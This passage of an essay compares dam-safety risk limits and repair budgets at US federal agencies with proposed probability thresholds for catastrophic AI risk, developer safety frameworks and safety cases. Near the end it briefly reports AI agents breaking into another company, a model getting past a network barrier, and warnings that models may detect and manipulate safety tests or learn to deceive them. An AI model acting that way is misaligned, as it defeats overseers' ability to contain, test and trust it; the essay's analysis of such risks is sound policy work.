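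The best evidence that the guidelines matter may be the Bureau of Reclamation's own complaint, in 2011, that its staff treated them as nearly absolute. The agency treats them similarly in its dealings with Congress. *Bureau Highlights* (2026), a summary of its budget request for 2027, states that the agency monitors dams to "ensure risks do not exceed public protection guidelines", which is a firmer commitment than the guidelines themselves contain.

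### Money for repairs in 2025 and 2026

Reclamation's repair funding has varied a lot from year to year. The figures below exclude $1.3 million a year for the Interior Department's wider dam-safety program.

| | 2025, actual | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating dams | $27.4 million | $30.4 million | $44.0 million |
| Repairing dams | $182.6 million | $73.2 million | $102.0 million |

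The repair budget fell by 60 percent in 2026, mainly because the administration asked for less. It requested $72.2 million, and Congress provided $73.2 million. Congress raised Reclamation's main account from the requested $1,112 million to $1,466 million, but only $1 million of the increase went to dam repairs.

The House committee's plans for 2027 follow a similar pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) lists $444 million in additions for rural water, fish passage, water conservation and delivery, and environmental work. Perhaps members of Congress trust the agency's figure for dam repairs and see no reason to change it. Or perhaps a new water supply wins more votes than a slightly smaller chance of a flood. Either way, the agency's budget request largely determines how fast Reclamation can bring its dams below the line, at least when annual appropriations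 fund the work.

In addition to its annual appropriations, Reclamation received $8.3 billion from the 2021 infrastructure act, including money for dam safety. The money came in five equal instalments, the last in 2026. It remains available until spent, but the 2027 budget request contains no new instalment.

Repairing one large dam can cost far more than the annual repair budget. Reclamation's main repair projects for 2027 are at B.F. Sisk Dam in California, Conconully Dam in Washington and Fresno Dam in Montana. Sisk is a very long earth embankment in an earthquake-prone area, and Reclamation has estimated that making it safe will cost about $1.1 billion, fifteen times the repair appropriation for 2026. If the other 14 active projects each cost as much as the hypothetical $60 million repair, they would need another $840 million. Managers can use the guidelines to decide which dam to repair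 first, but a dam far down the list may wait many years even if its risk clearly exceeds the limit.

The Corps has concentrated its requests even more. For 2026 the administration asked for $571 million for dam-safety work at Whittier Narrows in California. Its total request for building inland flood projects was $659 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so one dam accounted for 87 percent of it. Forsgren, testifying for the Army, described the wider flood budget as an effort to address the most significant flood risks facing communities.

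Prado Dam, also in California, took its place in the 2027 request. In *Complete Statement of Lieutenant General William H. “Butch” Graham, Jr*, the Corps' commander, General Graham (2026), told a House subcommittee that the request included $420 million for Prado and $46 million for Rough River Lake in Kentucky. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* lists another $55 million for Prado in a proposed new account for district salaries. The $420 million alone is 65 percent of the $647 million requested for inland flood construction.

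Reclamation requested 39 percent more for repairing dams and 45 percent more for evaluating them, although its overall request was 22 percent below what Congress had provided for 2026. It also planned for 3,752 full-time staff in 2027, 50 more than in 2026, but that total covers the whole agency, not just dam engineers. By June 18, 2026, the House committee had recommended $1.838 billion for Reclamation, compared with the $1.275 billion requested. For the Corps, the administration wanted to cut the water budget by 36 percent and fund no new construction projects, Willson (2026) reported in *Army Corps’ permitting program would dodge Trump’s budget ax*.

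General Graham said the Army's program aimed to produce "as much value as possible" from the available funds, a goal consistent with cost-benefit analysis. But he also told the subcommittee that the Corps selects repairs at its own dams "on a risk-informed basis", and he listed these repairs as a priority separate from the general search for economic, environmental and safety returns. Dam safety therefore seems to be budgeted on separate grounds, as the Corps' 2014 regulation would suggest.

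### Would a net-benefit test choose other dams?

Large sums for dams like Prado don't show whether the guidelines changed anything, because the same repairs might have passed a cost-benefit test. Suppose a dam above a large urban area needs a repair that costs $475 million, the amount requested for Prado, including salaries. At 3 percent interest, that is about $14 million a year. If preventing deaths were the only benefit counted, the repair would have to prevent about 1.1 expected deaths a year to break even, which is more than a thousand times the limit that both agencies use.

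Counting property damage changes the result. If a failure would kill 1,000 people and do $50 billion of damage, its total cost at $13 million per death is $63 billion. The repair then breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of failure by about 1 in 4,400. The Corps' societal limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a million per year. If the dam's yearly chance of failure is between roughly 1 in 4,400 and 1 in a million, the repair is needed to meet the limit but fails the net-benefit test. Above 1 in 4,400, a repair that removes nearly all the risk is justified under both approaches.

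Dams in the most urgent classes are the most likely to be above that range. The guidelines may therefore change little about the repairs the agencies do first, which also receive the most money. They should have the greatest effect on less urgent repairs and at dams above small towns, where a failure would destroy less property. Conconully and Fresno, both in thinly populated areas, would be more informative test cases than a dam above Los Angeles or Orange County, though even at those two dams the value of the stored water could be enough to justify the cost of a repair.

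Agencies also decide the order of repairs, which can differ even when the list of repairs is the same. An agency that ranked dams by net benefits would favor dams that threaten valuable property, while one that ranked them by risk to life would give more weight to those that threaten a campsite or a nursing home. Even if both agencies eventually repaired every dam above the risk limit, the order would determine which people lived with the danger for an extra ten years.

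### No comparison group

Measuring the guidelines' effect would require a similar set of dams whose owner made decisions by net benefits instead, and neither agency has run part of its portfolio that way. Comparing the periods before and after the guidelines would do little to isolate their effect, because flood forecasts, warning systems and inspections have changed too.

Failures are also far too rare to show whether the guidelines have made dams safer. The Corps' 700 dams and Reclamation's 366 add up to about 21,000 dam-years in two decades. If their average failure rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, they would have about a 12 percent chance of going twenty years without a failure. If the guidelines had cut that rate in half, the chance would be 34 percent. A record with no failures would be some evidence of improvement, but it could easily occur without any.

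The agencies can instead measure how far their own risk estimates have fallen, but an estimate can fall without any construction, as several did in Reclamation's old "expedited" category. A list of dams that have moved below the guideline therefore includes both repaired dams and dams that were never as dangerous as first estimated. Learning that a dam is safe is useful and may save the cost of a repair, but it doesn't reduce the risk to people downstream.

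*Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (Normand 2019), a report for Congress, traced the move to risk management. The April 2023 update still listed, as an issue Congress might examine, how effectively these practices reduce the risk to communities around and below the dams.

The agencies could partly answer this question without waiting for dams to fail. For each repair they have already chosen, they could calculate the cost per death prevented and check whether a net-benefit test would have rejected or postponed it. They would have to use the estimates made before each repair, despite their flaws. The Corps could start with its own records, since its regulation already contains the formula.

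## What each test would say about catastrophic AI risk

Several researchers have proposed limiting the risk from advanced AI much as the Corps and Reclamation limit the risk from dams, by setting a maximum probability for a given amount of harm. The worst possible harm from AI is far greater than the harm from any dam failure. Gilson (2026) describes two scenarios from the Stanford economist Charles Jones in which superhuman AI kills everyone. In one, somebody uses it to design a deadly virus, and in the other, the AI itself wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Rules that produce mostly similar results for dams produce very different results for human extinction.

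### Proposals to put a number on acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for such limits. It distinguishes a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. A company might set a capability threshold at the point where its system can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Under a risk threshold, the system might be allowed to raise the chance of a successful biological attack by at most 0.01 percentage points. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds. A company that releases a system accepts some risk under either kind of threshold, but a capability threshold does not require anyone to state how much.

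A stated limit lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently, because deaths from a cyberattack and deaths from an engineered virus are measured in the same unit. It also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable before a company has built an expensive system and has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is fine. Developers remain free to look for better safety measures, which is useful in a field that changes so fast.

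The main objection to a limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so motivated reasoning may distort the estimates instead of the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

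They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For now, a developer would use them mainly to help set its capability thresholds. Exceeding a risk threshold could also oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This is similar to Reclamation's dam safety case, in which the risk estimate is one part of a written argument.

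Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the added risk, as dam engineers do with incremental risk. They warn that if each company's baseline assumes that competitors will release dangerous systems anyway, each can describe its own contribution as small, and all can behave recklessly.

Choosing the risk limit is even harder. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, but the limits on the yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Few regulators have used a systematic cost-benefit analysis, though Koessler and colleagues think AI may need one because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. The maritime industry borrowed aviation's acceptable ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue wouldn't work well as a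 measure for AI, since a scientific breakthrough may be worth far more than anyone earns from it.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable risk after weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers, and companies must then show that their products are safe enough. For US nuclear plants, the limits are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. The flat parts of Reclamation's line are at the same two figures.

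Behrens and Özcan cite Teton Dam as an example of safety rules that came only after a disaster, and urge governments not to wait for one with AI. The history of dams suggests that even after a disaster, governments may not set numerical risk guidelines quickly. The 1978 Act contained no limit on risk, and Reclamation didn't issue its first numerical guidelines until 1997, 21 years after the dam failed.

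Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley took a stricter position in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that intolerable risks "are absolute" and that no benefit justifies failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. They want regulators to help set the thresholds, with wide margins of safety. For models that anyone can download and modify, for example, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. But their sample thresholds use letters instead of probabilities, such as a "z% increase" in the likelihood of losing control of an AI, so a developer can't yet tell whether a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe is allowed.

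Most later proposals leave the number for someone else to choose. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would have the project's board set it, and the board might choose a stricter limit for irreversible loss of control than for other dangers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation like the expert process behind aviation's figure of one in a billion, and notes that no major jurisdiction has done this for AI. The aviation figure applies to each flight-hour, and to failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, traces the idea of "red lines" for AI partly to bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. It objects that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.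 Developers' own policies also leave out the number, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's a score of 0 percent for stating its risk tolerance in numbers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) makes the most detailed attempt at numbers. It multiplies the yearly number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each success. It estimates that giving the public access to one of the most capable models would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. To get below the paper's reference line of $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. Many of the inputs are its own illustrative assumptions. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, whereas the paper's estimate is a yearly total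 made up mostly of small crimes.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. The method therefore gives a figure for frequent crimes with known costs, but not for the kind of event that might kill millions.

### The dam limits at 8 billion deaths

The dam guidelines include numbers, and extending them to human extinction shows how much the result depends on which rule is used. This example assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people at once, and it considers the yearly probability of that catastrophe from all AI systems combined.

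| Rule | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths per year at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the person most at risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Reclamation's floor | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Limit on expected deaths, extended without a floor | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |

The last figure is $0.001 / 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 1.25 \times 10^{-13}$, which is 800 million times stricter than the limit for an individual.

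For an event that would certainly kill $N$ people, the individual limit is always $10^{-4}$, while the limit on expected deaths is $10^{-3}/N$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-3}/N} = \frac{N}{10}$$

At 300 deaths the two limits differ by a factor of 30. The gap reaches a factor of 100 at 1,000 deaths, where Reclamation's floor stops it from growing. The limits look like versions of one rule when applied to dams because dam failures kill relatively few people. For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, the limit on expected deaths gets stricter as the world's population grows, while the individual limit is the same whether the world has 8 people or 8 billion.

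Adopting any of these figures for AI just because dam agencies use them would be a mistake. A yearly extinction probability of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about a 1 percent chance per century. The British regulator chose that figure for dangers that kill some people but leave society intact, and it may be far too lenient for extinction.

The floor of 1 in a million rests partly on Reclamation's view that making a very safe dam even safer is uneconomic. That reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because halving an annual risk of 1 in a million would prevent 4,000 expected deaths a year, worth $52 billion at $13 million each. If gross disproportion started at a ratio of 10, the "as low as reasonably practicable" test would require spending up to $520 billion a year to halve the risk.

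Nobody could show that a risk is as low as 1 in 8 trillion, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would far exceed the estimate, as it already does for dams at 1 in a million. Even a 1 in a million chance that the true yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 would put the total at 8,000 times the limit. In practice, the extended limit would ban any AI system that might conceivably cause extinction. People who regard the risk as absolutely intolerable may welcome that result, but they should defend it as a ban, because the dam agencies never meant their line to extend to extinction.

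### What a net-benefit test would allow

At an illustrative $13 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people are priced at about $10^{17}$, or $100,000 trillion. That is roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. If AI brought net benefits of $1 trillion a year, apart from the danger of extinction, the break-even probability would be

$$\frac{\$10^{12}}{\$1.04 \times 10^{17}} \approx 10^{-5} \text{ a year}$$

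A risk below 1 in 100,000 a year would pass. This threshold is ten times stricter than the individual limit and ten times more lenient than Reclamation's floor, but it changes in proportion to the benefits.

| Net benefits of AI per year | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| $13,000 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| $100 billion | 1 in a million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
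| $100 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

How much risk the benefits would offset also depends on how long they last. If running the risk for one year brought $1 trillion every year from then on, the benefits would be worth about $33 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate and would offset a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year.

The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, and nobody designed it for catastrophic risks. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, a value of $13 million means each person would pay $130 a year to eliminate it. That is plausible for an American, but many people in poor countries couldn't afford it. With larger risks, the multiplication stops making sense even for Americans. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death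 is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

People who pay for a safer car expect their children and their country to outlive them, so their payments don't show what they would give to prevent the deaths of everyone else or the loss of all later generations. The Kaldor-Hicks test fails too, because it depends on whether the winners could compensate the losers, and extinction would leave no winners or losers. Using American values worldwide probably makes the $10^{17}$ too high, while leaving out future generations makes it too low, perhaps by a great deal.

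The choice of test matters less if the risk is as high as some people fear. Jones writes that many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at 0.3 percent or more. If all of that were extinction risk, spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1 in 3,300 a year, three times the most lenient dam limit. AI would have to be worth about $31 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of world output, to break even at that risk. If it were worth $1 trillion a year, it would fail every test above.

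### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Economists usually handle such a large gamble with a model of how people value consumption and survival, instead of multiplying deaths by a fixed price. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with a very simple model, in which each year that society uses advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everybody. Society chooses how many years, $T$, to run the AI. All the growth and all the danger then arrive at once, and any survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

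If $c_0$ is consumption today, $g$ the growth rate, $\delta$ the yearly risk and $u$ the satisfaction, or utility, that people get from consumption, society maximizes

$$e^{-\delta T} \times u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

Society should stop when the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, reaches $g/\delta$. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is about 6. One more year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1 percent of 6 years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10 percent, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to further consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

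How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines, which economists describe with a number called $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If it is 2 or more, satisfaction can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume.

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
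|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss from another year is 12 percent and the gain is still only 10, so society should stop immediately whatever the value of $\gamma$. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely made up". The model is useful mainly for showing how a small change in an unknown number can reduce the recommended period of AI use from forty years to zero.

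The results for $\gamma$ of 2 or more hold even if AI could make people infinitely rich. With $\gamma$ at 2, utility today is 6 on the model's scale, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so a single gamble on infinite wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Jones calls such results conservative, and they are compared with accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. But a yearly risk of 1 percent is 100 times the individual dam limit and 10,000 times Reclamation's floor.

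Population size cancels out of the model because everyone shares both the gains and the danger. In this respect the model resembles the individual limit. It fits a society that chooses a risk for itself and divides the gains equally, but it poorly describes a company releasing a product. Jones also notes that people with different incomes would choose differently. Higher consumption might be worth a real risk of death to someone very poor, while a rich person has little to gain.

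Longer life is the important exception, because extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away, whereas extra wealth loses value as people get richer. Suppose AI would double everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80. If society ignored discounting and people not yet born, it could accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction without lowering the expected number of years lived. Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can make large existential risks acceptable, even in models that give heavy weight to the future.

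Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, summarized the paper for non-economists and extended it to the choice of how long to pause before using AI. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had produced a locally optimal answer instead of the best one overall. With the error fixed, pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones's simple model leaves out this option because it lets society decide only how long to run the AI, not whether to wait before using it.

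It is also unclear where the inputs would come from. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses a model by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, in which the best taxes and regulations depend on how much damage the technology might do, and asks how anyone would estimate that damage. The same question applies to Jones's yearly risk.

In his 2025 paper, Jones turned from whether to use AI to how much to spend on making it safer. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1 percent of output every year on reducing AI risk was justified, even with no value placed on future generations. The net-benefit approach therefore doesn't always favor the developer, since it can support a very large safety budget at a level of risk where Reclamation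 would start giving priority to other dams.

### The case for a fixed cap

The best argument for a cap is that it prevents large expected profits from justifying large risks to other people. If AI were worth $100 trillion a year, a net-benefit test would permit about a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, or roughly 9 percent over a century. Everyone would bear that risk, including people who never use AI and were never asked, while the benefits would go mainly to the companies and their customers. A developer can also make almost any risk pass the test by forecasting larger benefits, and the forecasters would often be people who expect to profit.

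A cap can take benefits into account. Koessler and colleagues think a regulator should always consider them when choosing the limit, even if nobody may appeal to them when applying it. Under that restriction, a company couldn't reopen the question of where the limit should be each time it forecast larger benefits. The Corps' guidelines are weaker on this point because they allow an exception for a dam with special benefits to society at large. Almost any developer of advanced AI would claim such an exception, and its claim would be strongest when the expected profits were highest.

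Extinction is also irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake afterward. An agency with hundreds of dams can tolerate some bad estimates, because errors partly cancel out over many repairs and engineers can correct their methods after a failure. Irreversibility supports a wide margin of safety, but it doesn't determine whether the cap should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

### The lives a cap could cost

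The best argument against a cap on extinction risk is that it could forbid an AI system that would save more lives than it took. Suppose a system would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine, but carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000. That risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year, so on average the system would save 920,000 more people than it killed. A cap of 1 in a million would still forbid it. The levee that saved the most lives likewise exceeded the limit on incremental risk.

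But if the system would save a million people a year, postponing it for a year would mean a million more deaths. Counting only expected deaths, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the total chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably object to a delay that lowers it by less.

This is a serious objection to any cap that doesn't account for lives saved, but it depends on generous assumptions. The million lives are as speculative as the extinction risk. The comparison counts only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. It also assumes that only the dangerous system could save those million people. If a narrower and safer medical system could save most of them, few people would die because of the cap, and the remaining case for the dangerous system would be mostly economic.

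A regulator could therefore refuse to let financial benefits justify a risk of extinction above the cap, but allow an exception when a system would clearly save more lives than it endangered and no safer system could do the same. That seems better than using only a cap or only a net-benefit test. Developers would also have a new reason to exaggerate how many lives they expect to save, so they would have to bear the burden of proving that the exception applies.

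## Whether dam-style limits could be applied to AI developers

A cap on catastrophic AI risk is useful only if someone can tell when a developer exceeds it and can respond. Dam engineers check whether a dam meets its limit by listing the ways it could fail, looking at how often similar dams have failed, and estimating how many people a failure would kill. The limit applies to a single, fixed structure. Its owner answers to the public, and managers can order a repair and lower the reservoir until it is done. AI developers can list some of the ways their systems might cause a disaster, but they have almost no record of failures to work from, and they mostly decide for themselves when a risk is too high.

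### Thresholds for what a model can do

Developers currently set limits on capabilities, not on probabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the published policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds among their shared features. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body, developers usually check first whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, they decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release it or train it further. This second decision is closer to a dam limit because it concerns the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

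Three leading developers decide whether to accept a model's remaining risk without stating a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, sorts models into three tiers for most dangers. A model reaches the second biological tier if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm before it accepts the remaining risk, but its acceptance rule gives no figure for an acceptable probability.

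Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) automatically treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar harms have happened. Google acknowledges that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis".

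Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains some numbers, but they measure capability. One threshold is an AI that could replace the company's whole research staff for at most about five times the cost. When an AI passes a threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic also promises to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is closer to a net-benefit test than to a dam limit.

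The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't supply the missing figure either. Under the Code, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it, developers are to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin that allows for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. Developers may express a risk as a probability distribution or simply call it "moderate" or "critical". The Code's numerical example contains only the placeholder "X-Y%".

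A capability threshold resembles the old "high hazard" class for dams, which also gave no indication of how likely a disaster was.

### Failure modes without a failure record

AI researchers describe disasters as chains of events, much as dam engineers do. One method in *Open Problems* starts with representative scenarios and breaks each into steps. Researchers estimate how each step would go without AI, then use an AI model's test scores to judge how much its help would change that step. They have applied the method to nine cybersecurity risk models.

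Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on small hospitals. They get into the network in a tenth of cases, go unnoticed in a fifth of those, and do damage in half of the remainder. This gives 10 successful attacks a year, which at $2 million each cause $20 million of harm. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of getting in, there are 40 successful attacks and $80 million of harm, so AI adds $60 million a year.

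But the researchers may be unsure about both changes. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1,500 to 4,000 and the chance of getting in could be from 0.15 to 0.4, the added harm is between $25 million and $300 million. That twelvefold range is no wider than the ranges dam engineers accept for deaths. Cyberattacks are also common enough for researchers to check the estimate against real losses after a year or two.

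No such check exists for the loss of control over an advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' numerical estimates of AI risks often come from experts rather than historical data. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

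A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year. That exceeds the individual dam limit, as does the figure that Jones attributes to many experts. But both figures rest on opinion, which is weak evidence compared with the soil tests and earthquake records behind a dam estimate, and they concern the whole field rather than any one developer.

The engineer contrasts these figures with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who would have left the Manhattan Project if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. A 5 percent risk is about 17,000 times that limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a huge research effort might together make the risk up to a thousand times smaller, which would still leave it well above Compton's figure. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk because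 they understood the physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how an advanced AI will behave.

Records of near misses might help, as accident records do for dams. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", including one that July in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. To turn such a count into a frequency, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and how closely the developer monitored them, since closer monitoring will find more incidents.

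AI also differs from a dam in how it responds to testing. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The former ExxonMobil engineer adds that training a model to pass tests for deception may also teach it to deceive better. The developer would then see fewer failures while the danger stayed the same or grew. Attackers cause a similar problem because, unlike floods, they look for the weakest safeguard.

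### A baseline that developers choose

Many developers count only the *marginal risk* of a model, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. Dam engineers calculate incremental risk in a similar way, by subtracting the deaths that a flood would cause even if the dam held. They may disagree about that baseline, but they calculate it from the river and the spillway, so an owner can't reduce a dam's incremental risk by pointing to a worse dam elsewhere.

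AI developers choose their own baselines for judging how much risk a model adds. OpenAI compares a model's help to novice weapon-makers with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with the best AI models of 2023. Google considers what other public models offer now, and reasons that if they are just as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

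A baseline fixed at a particular year works more like the river, because competitors' releases don't change it. With a moving baseline, a model could be unacceptable in January and acceptable in June because a careless competitor had released a similar one in the spring. The developer would face a weaker test even though the world had become more dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI would have to confirm that the release didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

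Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe to the risk from existing models. After 30 releases the total could be 3 in 10,000, three times the individual dam limit, even though every model met the regulator's limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

There is still a good argument for considering marginal risk. If attackers can already get everything they need from a rival's model, holding back a better-protected one saves nobody. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. A rule that ignored marginal risk could do harm, much as the incremental limit could have ruled out the levee that saved the most lives.

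The Corps deals with this problem at dams by using a separate chart for the flooding that would happen anyway. Similarly, Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This makes the baseline visible, though Anthropic still chooses it.

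### One model, one company or the whole industry

Reclamation's limit applies to the same reservoir for decades. An AI developer may replace its model within months, run many copies of it, or publish it for others to modify. Google therefore repeats its full assessment when a later version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the original case for release. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models and some internal ones.

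A regulator would also have to decide which risks to add together. A model's risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control could each be below a limit but together exceed it, as can the risks from a dam's different failure modes. But *Open Problems* finds that developers mostly judge each danger separately and often leave out any rule for combining them.

For extinction, even a limit on each company's total risk would be too narrow, since people care about the combined risk from all developers. Suppose a regulator capped that combined risk at 1 in 100,000 a year and divided it equally among 20 models. Each model could have at most a 1 in 2 million chance of causing extinction each year, and that allowance would shrink whenever a new company entered the market. The dam agencies have never had to divide up a total, because they don't cap the combined risk of their dams.

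They would also have to agree on what harm to count. OpenAI includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so the flood failure at the hypothetical embankment would qualify. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats. The dam agencies' sloping line allows a yearly probability of up to 1 in 50,000 for a disaster with 50 deaths, which would be far too lenient for extinction. So a single limit on the chance of "catastrophe" would mean little until a regulator chose one definition.

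### Safety cases before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, an organized argument about risk with supporting evidence. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release.

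Reclamation's dam safety case starts from an estimated risk and a published limit, and the team explains how far to trust the estimate. An AI safety case may have neither an estimate nor a limit. *Open Problems* mentions proposals for developers to argue that the chance of catastrophe stays below a set threshold while a model is in use, which would be much closer to Reclamation's version. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

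OpenAI's rule is stricter than Reclamation's in one respect. When confidence in a risk estimate is low, Reclamation usually keeps the dam operating while it studies the risk. OpenAI would require the documentation before training continued, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the British "reasonably practicable" test puts it on the owner.

A safety case still can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. *Open Problems* warns that this could create a false sense of safety, particularly where the risks are numerous and hard to define. The reviewers at Oroville all worked from the same mistaken description of the rock, and a developer's employees could likewise share a mistaken belief about a model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that safety cases don't aim to cover every important scenario or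 estimate how likely each one is. They want developers to do that work separately and use the results as evidence in the safety case.

### Who can lower the reservoir

AI developers can act faster than dam owners in an emergency. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past a network barrier in September 2026. The company has built a system that can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. At Isabella Dam, by contrast, the Corps kept the lake low for about 16 years while it planned and built a repair. But a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

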